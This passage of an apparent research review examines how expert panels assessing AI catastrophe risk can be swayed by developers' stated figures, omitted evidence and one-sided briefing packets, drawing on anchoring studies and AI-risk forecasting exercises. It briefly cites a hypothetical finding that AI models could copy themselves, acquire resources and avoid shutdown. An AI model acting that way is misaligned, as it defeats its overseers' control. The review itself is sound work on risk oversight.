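*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If panel members' estimates had a standard deviation of one log10 unit, an effect of that size between two groups would make one group's typical estimate almost seven times the other's. This is only an illustration, because the average covers very different anchors and tasks.

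The pull was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the quantity people were estimating, or when people just happened to see it. Legal studies show a similar average pull but more sign of publication bias. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found that high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after correcting for results that seemed to be missing.

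The basic anchoring effect has replicated well. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Many Labs project asked about 5,000 people four estimation questions from a 1995 study. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that the effects were two to three times larger than in the original, but the review found that the raw gaps between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups shrank on all four questions. The effects may have grown while the gaps shrank because answers varied less within each group, which makes a given gap larger in standard deviations. The raw gap is more useful for a panel because it shows how far the estimate moves.

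The evidence for random anchors is weaker. In a 2003 experiment, 55 business students offered more for wine and other goods if their social security numbers ended in high digits. The review lists two later experiments that used dice rolls as anchors for the prices people would accept for goods, and neither found an effect. One of the review's readers recalls a workshop of about 12 forecasters whose probability estimates differed roughly tenfold depending on a number printed in the corner of the page. But this is one person's memory, and a large replication of a published experiment on such incidental numbers found no effect, so organisers probably needn't worry about page numbers.

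These failures are hard to reconcile with the results of the lawyers' dice study. One difference is that the lawyers first had to say whether the demand was too high or too low. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that the effect can disappear when experimenters omit that step. But Bystranowski and colleagues found no reliable difference between legal studies with and without it, so the step may not be the whole explanation. A panel asked to check a developer's assessment will judge whether the figure is too high or too low anyway, as part of the check.

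A simpler explanation is that numbers influence people most when they seem informative. If an experimenter asks whether a quantity is above or below 1,000, a sensible participant may suspect that the answer is near 1,000. This doesn't explain why the number influenced the lawyers, most of whom called it irrelevant. But it does suggest that much of the influence of a developer's figure would come from trust in the developer, so the main question would be whether people place too much trust in a source that has a stake in the answer.

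### Advice from someone with a stake in the answer

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied this by having people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and received a suggested value from an adviser who could look at it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one version, estimators learned that their adviser would earn more if they guessed high.

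Estimators who knew about their advisers' conflict of interest discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration by advisers who knew the conflict had been disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that these advisers exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so once a warning had been given, and because they expected their advice to be discounted.

An AI developer is in a different position from an adviser with a jar of coins. It publishes its reasoning, its staff and outside reviewers may contradict it, and a later incident could show that it was wrong. These pressures may keep it more honest. The finding about estimators seems more likely to apply to expert panels. A panel already knows that a developer has an interest in a low figure, and the experiment suggests that knowing this is not enough to make the right correction. Panel members also can't check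 the developer's figure against a known answer afterwards, so they can't learn from experience how large the correction should be.

### What carries over to AI risk

No known published experiment has varied the developer's figures given to panels assessing the same AI model. The closest evidence is from the public, whose estimates of extinction risk fell sharply after they saw examples of very unlikely events (see the next section). The size of the effect on expert panels has to be inferred from other fields.

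Knowledge of the subject should weaken the pull. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, people who felt they knew more about a question anchored less. The LessWrong review cites the 1995 study, in which anchors had a huge effect on estimates of the number of babies born each day and a small one on estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York. Professional status makes less difference. In the legal studies, the effect was 0.84 standard deviations for professionals and 0.94 for lay people, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI researcher may know a great deal about how models work and still have little idea whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% or 1%. Most experts know little about that question, so a stated figure should pull their estimates strongly.

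Strong prior views probably also weaken the pull of a stated figure. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk remained far apart after long discussion, and one company's figure would presumably not move either group much. But people with such strong views tend to give a panel's highest and lowest estimates. The median depends on the members in the middle, who may be less sure of their views and easier to move.

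The evidence conflicts on whether extreme anchors have larger effects than moderate ones. Bystranowski and colleagues found the largest effects for moderate anchors, though the differences were not statistically reliable. The metastudy found that more extreme anchors had larger effects. Both could be true if an extreme anchor moves people further in total but over a smaller share of the distance to the anchor. When probabilities are very small, people may not notice that an anchor is extreme. A figure of 0.0001% is a hundred times lower than 0.01%, but many readers take both to mean "almost never".

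A figure like 0.0137% might look more authoritative than "about 0.01%". *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision in Price Decisions* reports that more precise prices pull amateurs more strongly, but that extreme precision can backfire with experts. The metastudy found little or no effect of precision, so precision is probably a minor concern.

Organisers also can't solve the problem by recruiting people who resist anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* found that most tests of individual susceptibility have very low reliability, so someone who resists an anchor in one test may well follow one in the next.

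A reasonable guess for a panel's anchoring index is 0.3 to 0.5. The index was 0.36 in both the wheel of fortune and student prosecutor studies, and people given advice move 0.32 to 0.48 of the way toward it. The panel's index could be higher, since the estate agents' was 0.67. With an index of 0.3 to 0.5, if a developer lowered its stated figure tenfold with no change in the evidence, the panel's re-estimate would fall by a factor of two to three. Members of many panels disagree by more than that, but a larger panel would not average out this error because its members would share it.

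### Other numbers in the packet

A developer's overall figure is one possible anchor, and the individual probabilities that go into an estimate are another. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people who combine several probabilities start from one of them and adjust too little. In one experiment, people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to a simple 50% bet, because they had stayed too close to the 90%. They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance).

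A risk assessment can lead panel members to estimate too low or too high. Suppose a packet lists eight independent pathways to catastrophe and puts each at 0.5%. The chance that at least one occurs is about 3.9%, but a member who starts from 0.5% will probably estimate too low. Within a pathway, if three steps must all happen and each has a 30% chance, the chance of all three is 2.7%, and a member who starts from 30% will probably stay too high. So a developer that breaks a risk into parts may move the panel's estimate up or down without stating a total.

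The question can also supply an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to choose values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so extreme that the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond them. A second group received the median choices and gave the odds for each. Without bias, their answer should have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, perhaps because they started from even odds or from the value in the question. Their less extreme odds happened to be more accurate. Events that the first group had put at 10% occurred 24% of the time, while events that the second group put at 34% on average occurred 26% of the time. An anchor can therefore offset another error, in this case overconfidence. But for a catastrophe with a true probability far below 1%, a pull towards even odds would make the estimate much too high.

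### Can "very low" act as an anchor?

Anthropic publishes ratings in words, so a panel reviewing one of its reports might have no number to anchor on. Whether that would protect the panel depends on which of the three explanations applies. Adjustment needs a starting point, and a word provides one only if the reader turns it into a number. Scale distortion also needs a number. Selective recall does not, because "very low" is enough to make someone think of reasons why the risk would be very low.

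A rating given in words may also influence a panel member's estimate. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a model by Hans and Reyna in which jurors first decide whether any damages are due, then whether they should be low, medium or high, and only then choose a sum that fits. Panel members may arrive at a probability in a similar way. A rating of "very low" would then supply the middle step, leaving them only to choose a number that fits it. Earley, Hoffman and Joe's concern about auditors is consistent with this, since management's conclusions can be hard to ignore even when they contain no figure.

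None of this is direct evidence about verbal risk ratings. If they do act as anchors, their effect is probably less uniform than that of a number. Suppose two panel members both start at 0.1%, but one takes "very low" to mean 1% and the other takes it to mean 0.001%. The rating could pull the first estimate up and the second down. The panel's median might not move, and an organiser who looked only at the median would conclude that the rating had no influence. An organiser who tried to clarify the rating by adding "that is, below 0.1%" would give everyone the same numerical anchor, one the developer never stated.

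## How much have AI risk estimates moved in existing forecasting exercises?

The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked a sample of the public for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 600,000 times lower the second time. In the accompanying tournament, experts and superforecasters debated the same risk for four months and hardly changed their estimates. A panel reviewing a developer's figure could behave like either group, so it matters whether the difference came from the people or from the material they saw.

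### Two answers from the same public

The institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. The median was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The institute then went back to the sample with ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time respondents answered in the form "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

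Anchoring on the examples is only one possible explanation, because the institute also changed the response format. People mostly see percentages in contexts like elections, where 5% is low, and "1 in X" odds in contexts like lotteries, where X can be in the millions. Respondents might therefore have given a much lower probability in the "1 in X" format even without examples. It's impossible to tell from the survey how much each change contributed.

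Part of the fall may also have come from respondents learning to express small probabilities. Someone who answers 2% to mean "almost certainly not" is rating AI extinction as 6,000 times as likely as death by lightning, and may not intend to. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

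The results of a later version of the survey are harder to explain as learning. The institute removed the lowest-probability examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They seem to have been ranking AI extinction as less likely than anything else listed, rather than estimating its probability, so their answers depended on where the organisers had ended the list. A table of base rates in a briefing packet could have the same effect, even though base rates look neutral and anyone can supply them.

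Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, and no later test on either group is known. Their estimates should be harder to move, because many experts already have considered views and superforecasters work with small probabilities all the time. But the public's shift was so large that an effect one-sixth the size on a log scale would still divide a panel's estimate by about nine.

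Experts' forecasts also depend on the format of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, used two formats for its timing questions. Researchers either named the year by which an event would reach a given probability or gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The formats are logically equivalent, but the paper reports that they led to different forecasts on every prediction question. Those questions concerned timing, not catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a tiny risk.

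### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They worked through 59 questions in stages, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Participants made private forecasts, discussed them within their own group and could then submit new ones. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions before each member forecast again. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash.

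These were the final medians for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year span.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

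For AI extinction, Karger gives starting medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The gap between them more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds, from 1.10 to 0.91. Both groups lowered their estimates, and the gap narrowed because the experts lowered theirs further. Karger adds that news at the time, such as growing attention to AI safety, could explain the experts' change as well as persuasion could.

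Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), find it puzzling that estimates changed so little if participants were ideal Bayesians weighing evidence about a distant future. It is less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, knowing that nobody would soon prove them wrong. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

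Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in comment threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

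However, forecasters who don't change their estimates haven't necessarily failed to learn, because hearing an argument they have already accounted for gives them little reason to update. It is also unclear which group should have moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate.

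One of Karger's anecdotes is relevant to developers' figures. An expert based a forecast on the risk given in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the discussion made no progress. So a known authority's figure, given without supporting reasoning, doesn't persuade everyone. It could still have some influence on people who reject it, as the dice did on lawyers who called them irrelevant.

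### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament report suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For the study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

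The sceptics read something close to a briefing packet that favoured the concerned side. It consisted of Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and related material that staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

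| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by only about 8% in log-odds, even though each group's list of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other group had written. Ignorance of the other side's case therefore doesn't explain why the gap shrank so little.

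Some of that small movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, four lowered their estimates, five raised them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typo.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. One was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says this would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. They gave it only about a 1% chance of happening, so they didn't expect to change their minds. They doubted long theoretical arguments but were willing to raise their estimates in response to a demonstration. For a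 panel with members like these, the incident record and the capability results matter more than the developer's argument.

Low estimates are also unlikely to rise much, for a mathematical reason that Rosenberg and colleagues point out. A coherent forecaster at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later being above 1%, because the average of the possible future estimates has to equal the present one. Most coherent sceptics should therefore expect their estimates to stay roughly the same or drift down, with a small chance of a big jump, and would have predicted no jump over the eight weeks.

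The institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so their reluctance to change their estimates is weak evidence about panel members without firm views. A survey at Harvard suggests that such people change their estimates more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience before and after an hour-long event. Soares, who prominently argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave a talk and answered questions and counterarguments. Of the 89 people who completed both polls, 33% raised their estimate of the risk and 7% lowered it.

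| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had similar estimates beforehand, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the newcomers' larger shift. But people rated their own expertise, and only ten claimed the top level. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no control group, and some of the audience may have felt that higher answers were expected of them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence. If the same holds for panels, a member's confidence after reading a briefing packet could reflect how new the material was to them rather than how good it was.

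### A review with the author's numbers in the text

Forecasters in these exercises were not asked to check a particular assessment. In 2023, Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, had some of them review Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the risk by 2070 into six premises and gives a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the review. The reviewers read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own for the same premises, much as a panel would with a developer's report.

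| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced, agentic AI becomes feasible | 65% | 80% | +0.33 |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | +0.35 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 58% | +0.32 |
| Misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 25% | −0.75 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | −1.10 |
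| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | −1.45 |
| All six | 5% | 1% | −0.72 |

The superforecasters gave slightly higher probabilities than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would exist, and much lower probabilities for the steps that would follow. An overall figure alone would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to have a panel estimate each step. But step estimates don't replace an overall one. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, while their overall figure was 1%. The gap isn't necessarily an error, because the median of several people's products can differ a lot from the product of their medians.

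We can't tell whether Carlsmith's figures influenced the superforecasters' estimates, because nobody gave a second group the same report with the probabilities removed. The superforecasters disagreed with every premise and their total was 1%, a fifth of his 5%, but an anchored estimate can still be far from the anchor. His figures would have raised their estimate tenfold if the second group had said 0.1%, and not at all if it had said 1%.

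The tournament is only a rough substitute for that missing group. Its superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while Carlsmith's reviewers gave more than twice that by 2070 for a broader outcome, which includes futures where humanity survives but permanently loses control. The higher figure could reflect a pull towards 5%, a persuasive report or the broader definition. On a separate question, the reviewers gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their figure for Carlsmith's first premise. That gap could also be due to wording, since the two questions define the technology differently.

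Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. He hadn't found their written arguments convincing, and he wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on such long-term questions. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he did. This last reason is an example of the break-even point from Easwaran and colleagues, since a reviewer's lower estimate gives new information only if it is lower than expected.

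Another review ended in near agreement. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, if it gave many more science graduates the ability to make a virus and plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and arrived at similar medians. They may have agreed because the model was sound or because they stayed close to its numbers. Since they had read the author's figure, their agreement can't show which explanation is right, and the disagreement in Carlsmith's case couldn't either.

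### Estimates tied to test results

Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how a piece of evidence would change their estimates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It was 1.5% when they assumed that language models had acquired several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

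The researchers then ran that test on human teams for comparison and found that models had already passed the threshold, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. Many of the experts were therefore wrong about a fact that the briefing materials could have included when they gave their 0.3% estimate. It is less certain that they should now say 1.5%, because the virology test was only one of the capabilities in the condition. But the study shows that one missing test result can make a panel's estimate out of date when it is published, even if the panel's reasoning is unbiased.

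Conditional estimates also protect against some spin, because experts say what a result would mean before they know it. They can't easily explain it away afterwards, and a developer can't choose how to present it to them. But the experts have to guess how they would react, and someone asked for two numbers side by side may feel obliged to make them differ.

The institute has also shown forecasters the results of a real study, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site of whether language models help novices do biology in a wet lab. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range after they learned the results. But they saw each other's forecasts at the same time, so the narrower range could reflect the trial, the other forecasts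 or both. The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. In their view, even strong evidence about one step should change the estimate of the final risk by much less than it changes the estimate for that step.

The 2025 cyber risk elicitations by Murray and colleagues also tie experts' estimates to benchmark tasks. Experts judge the steps of an attack assuming that an AI model can do tasks of a certain difficulty, and they have baseline values to start from. Baselines help because few people know how often a given kind of attack succeeds today, but they also strongly influence the answer. An expert who thinks AI doubles the success rate of a step will say 10% if the baseline is 5%, and 20% if it is 10%. That is an anchoring index of 1 on a log scale, even though the expert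 has made no mistake.

### Two futures for the same panel

The most current estimates come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys. LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. For many of the questions, participants received descriptions of two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Participants did not receive a packet about any company's model.

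The Forecasting Research Institute reported these as the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity.

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

A paragraph about how capable AI will be in 2030 therefore changed the experts' estimates more than months of debate changed anyone's in the earlier exercises. This is reasonable if the experts are mainly unsure about how capable AI will be. But a briefing packet that led them to expect slower progress would also lower their estimates several-fold, even if it never mentioned risk. This could most obviously happen through capability scores for unreleased models, since only the developer can supply them.

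The same two scenarios had a smaller effect on estimates of cybercrime. Experts expected losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $70 billion with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress, a ratio of about 1.5. Dollar losses and probabilities of catastrophe are different quantities, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, experts estimating cybercrime can start from recorded losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and this limits how much a scenario changes their estimates.

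A developer can influence such a panel without briefing it. Forecasters in the wave also estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities already existed.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study with 272 participants, also used two scenarios, one with business as usual and one with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce risk. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second, and expected severity was lower in the second for all 24 risks. According to the paper, the organisers deliberately left the efforts vague because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would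 anchor respondents on a number that few could interpret. As a result, each expert may have imagined different policies. A developer's packet has the same problem when it describes safeguards, since the panel has to guess what a vague description means but can anchor on the number in a precise one.

### Which people and which inputs moved the numbers

Log-odds put the changes in estimates on one scale. The last two rows compare experts' answers under different hypothetical conditions, so they show what experts say would change their estimates rather than changes they actually made.

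| Who | Input | Change in median | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | Rare-event examples and a "1 in X" format | 2% to 1 in 30 million | −5.8 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Four months of debate | 0.5% to 0.38% | −0.1 |
| AI experts in the tournament | Four months of debate | 6% to 3% | −0.3 |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | Eight weeks of reading and calls | 0.10% to 0.12% | +0.1 |
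| Concerned participants in the collaboration | Eight weeks of calls and debate | 25% to 20% | −0.1 |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | Assumed AI capabilities | 0.3% to 1.5% | +0.7 |
| Experts in the 2026 panel wave | Rapid instead of slow progress, risk by 2030 | 0.08% to 1% | +1.1 |

Arguments did little to change the estimates of people who already had a view. Actual or assumed facts about what AI can do had considerably more effect. Events also played a part. The concerned participants who explained why they had lowered their estimates mostly cited the news. The largest shift was among members of the public, and it came from examples and an answer format that contained no information about AI. The most important question these exercises leave open is whether the same things would sway experts, even to a much smaller degree.

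The previous section's guess was that a developer's figure ten times lower would reduce a panel's estimate by a factor of two to three, or 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds. Four months of debate moved the tournament's AI experts by that much at most, so the guess could be too high for people with firm opinions. But the debates were about AI in general, and many participants already had a number they were used to defending. Hardly anyone would have a settled probability for a single unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so on that question even an AI expert may be closer to the newcomers at Harvard than to the veterans of the tournament.

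## What happens to the estimate when evidence is left out, by accident or by choice?

The biosecurity experts who put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% did not know that language models could already match a top team of virologists on a laboratory test, because nobody had yet made the comparison. In other cases, the developer has the missing result and chooses to leave it out. A panel might read the same packet in both cases, but it should draw different conclusions, because a deliberate omission can be a strong clue to what the missing result shows, while an accidental one is no clue.

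Experiments on both kinds of gap have found that people correct for them too little, often even when they know that something is missing.

### A list with items missing

A fault tree sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, so that people can estimate each branch. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a tree with seven branches of reasons why a car might not start: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 such cases and divided them among the branches. Other groups got a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Cars still fail in those ways, so anyone who noticed the gap should have put those cases under "all other problems".

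| Who | "All other problems" on the full tree | What it should have been on the short tree | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Experienced mechanics | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Mechanics know perfectly well that ignition systems fail, yet they restored only about 40% of the missing share. The students restored about 16%.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations. People may not think of causes that nobody has listed for them, they may be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or they may trust whoever drew the fault tree to have included everything important. That trust would be reasonable if the author were competent and impartial. A panel has less reason to trust a developer's list of the ways its own model could cause harm.

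The mechanics divided a fixed total of 100 cases, whereas a panel estimates the total itself, so a missing pathway can lower the whole estimate. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and the packet omits pathways that account for 0.4 percentage points. A panel that restored between 16% and 41% of the missing part would estimate 0.66% to 0.76%, a small error by the standards of this subject. If the omitted pathways account for 0.9 points, the panel would estimate 0.24% to 0.47%, which is too low by a factor of two to four. An incomplete list therefore seriously distorts the estimate only when it omits the main danger. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's eight misalignment pathways are a poor sample would matter most if some unlisted danger is larger than all eight together.

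### The same risk in more pieces

Splitting a branch can change its weight even when nothing is removed. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two, people assigned more cases to the same set of faults. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, describes a general pattern in which people usually give an event a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its separate parts. Psychologists call listing the parts separately "unpacking".

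Suppose a panel member puts the total risk from misalignment at 0.1%. The organisers then ask about eight pathways one at a time, and the member finds each one far-fetched and writes 0.05% every time. If the pathways don't overlap, the total is now 0.4%, though the member has learned nothing new. Part of the rise could be an improvement, if the list reminded the member of a forgotten pathway. But with tiny probabilities, much of it probably comes from a reluctance to write numbers like 0.01%, which raises each of the eight answers.

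This applies only to alternative routes to the same harm. Splitting a single route into successive steps can have the opposite effect, as in the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Koehler and colleagues note that people give an event a lower probability when someone lists the alternatives to it in detail. A developer could describe twelve safeguards under twelve headings and cover the ways they might fail in one paragraph on "residual risk". Even if every sentence were true and nothing were missing, the panel's estimate of the risk would probably be lower than if the developer had described one "safeguard system" and twelve ways around it.

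### Knowing that you have heard only one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) repeatedly told participants that they were getting only part of the material, which ruled out the explanation that people simply fail to notice gaps. In the first experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes. Some read neutral background and one side's arguments. Others, the "jurors", read both sides' arguments and voted. Everyone then estimated how many of 20 such jurors had sided with the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

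| What people had read | First experiment: mean estimate | Video experiment: mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's arguments only | 12.3 votes | 12.6 votes |
| Both sides | 11.3 votes | 9.9 votes |
| Defendant's arguments only | 9.5 votes | 7.7 votes |

In the video experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments for two of the cases, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about three votes to five. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments.

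Everyone had read the background summary, and the arguments added no facts to it. Reading one side's account of what the facts meant swayed people. A panel could therefore see every test result and incident and still lean towards the developer if its packet contained only the developer's argument.

People who had read one side also gave slightly narrower ranges than people who had read both (10.4 votes wide against 11.1 in the first experiment), although their estimates were generally no more accurate and often less so. The difference is small, but people missing half the arguments ought to be less certain. Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and one side's arguments are more consistent than those of two conflicting sides. An organiser who sees a narrow range from a panel could therefore mistake a one-sided packet for good evidence.

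In the last experiment, a simple question removed much of the bias. Half of the participants first said whether they expected the absent side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between those who had seen the plaintiff's case and those who had seen the defendant's was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. On average, people rated the absent side as only slightly weaker, so they had failed to think about it until asked rather than dismissed it. It is less clear that the question would work as well on an AI panel, because a forecaster may have little idea what a critic with access to the developer's systems would say about its monitoring, whereas a student can easily guess what a drugstore's lawyer would say about a false arrest.

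### Averaging what is on the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied estimates made when a rule filters the evidence people see, which makes the missing evidence harder to identify than in a one-sided lawsuit. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others at random only if fewer than three agreed. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they started.

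In one round the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 to anyone who had guessed "above". The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so 70 was the best guess for each, and the best estimate of the average was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130, and the median answer was 120. In a comparison group, the missing numbers appeared as 70s, and the median was 110. Both groups had the same information, so the gap came entirely from the first group having to infer part of it.

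The overall bias was about half of what it would have been if everyone had ignored the missing numbers, but hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. About half of the participants followed a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected for the missing numbers completely or ignored them completely. If expert panels split the same way, the median could depend on which group has one more member. On a panel of five, two members who ignored the missing numbers might not affect the median, but three could determine it.

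In one variation, the computer left numbers out at random, and people ignored the missing numbers about as often, so difficulty with the idea of selection can't be the whole reason they do it. Feedback on six practice tasks didn't reduce the neglect. An on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut it by about half, which fits with the effect of the single question in Brenner and colleagues' experiment.

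In *Some Conditions (Not) Affecting Selection Neglect*, participants showed no sign of the error when they knew the exact selection rule and the problem was simple enough. When the rule was ambiguous, they treated the evidence as a random sample and became more confident as they saw more of it, even though the evidence increasingly pointed to a selection problem. A panel nearly always knows that a developer has chosen what to include but not by what rule, and its inference is far harder than averaging six numbers.

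Superforecasters may be better at allowing for evidence they haven't seen than these participants, who were all working on unfamiliar puzzles for course credit or a few euros. But the mechanics, working in their own trade, still accounted for less than half of what was missing.

### One pass out of ten

A developer with a stake in the answer can exploit this without stating anything false. Suppose a panel starts with a 30% chance that a model is hazardous. A safety test passes 90% of safe models and 20% of hazardous ones, and the packet reports that the model passed. If this was the only test, Bayes' theorem gives:

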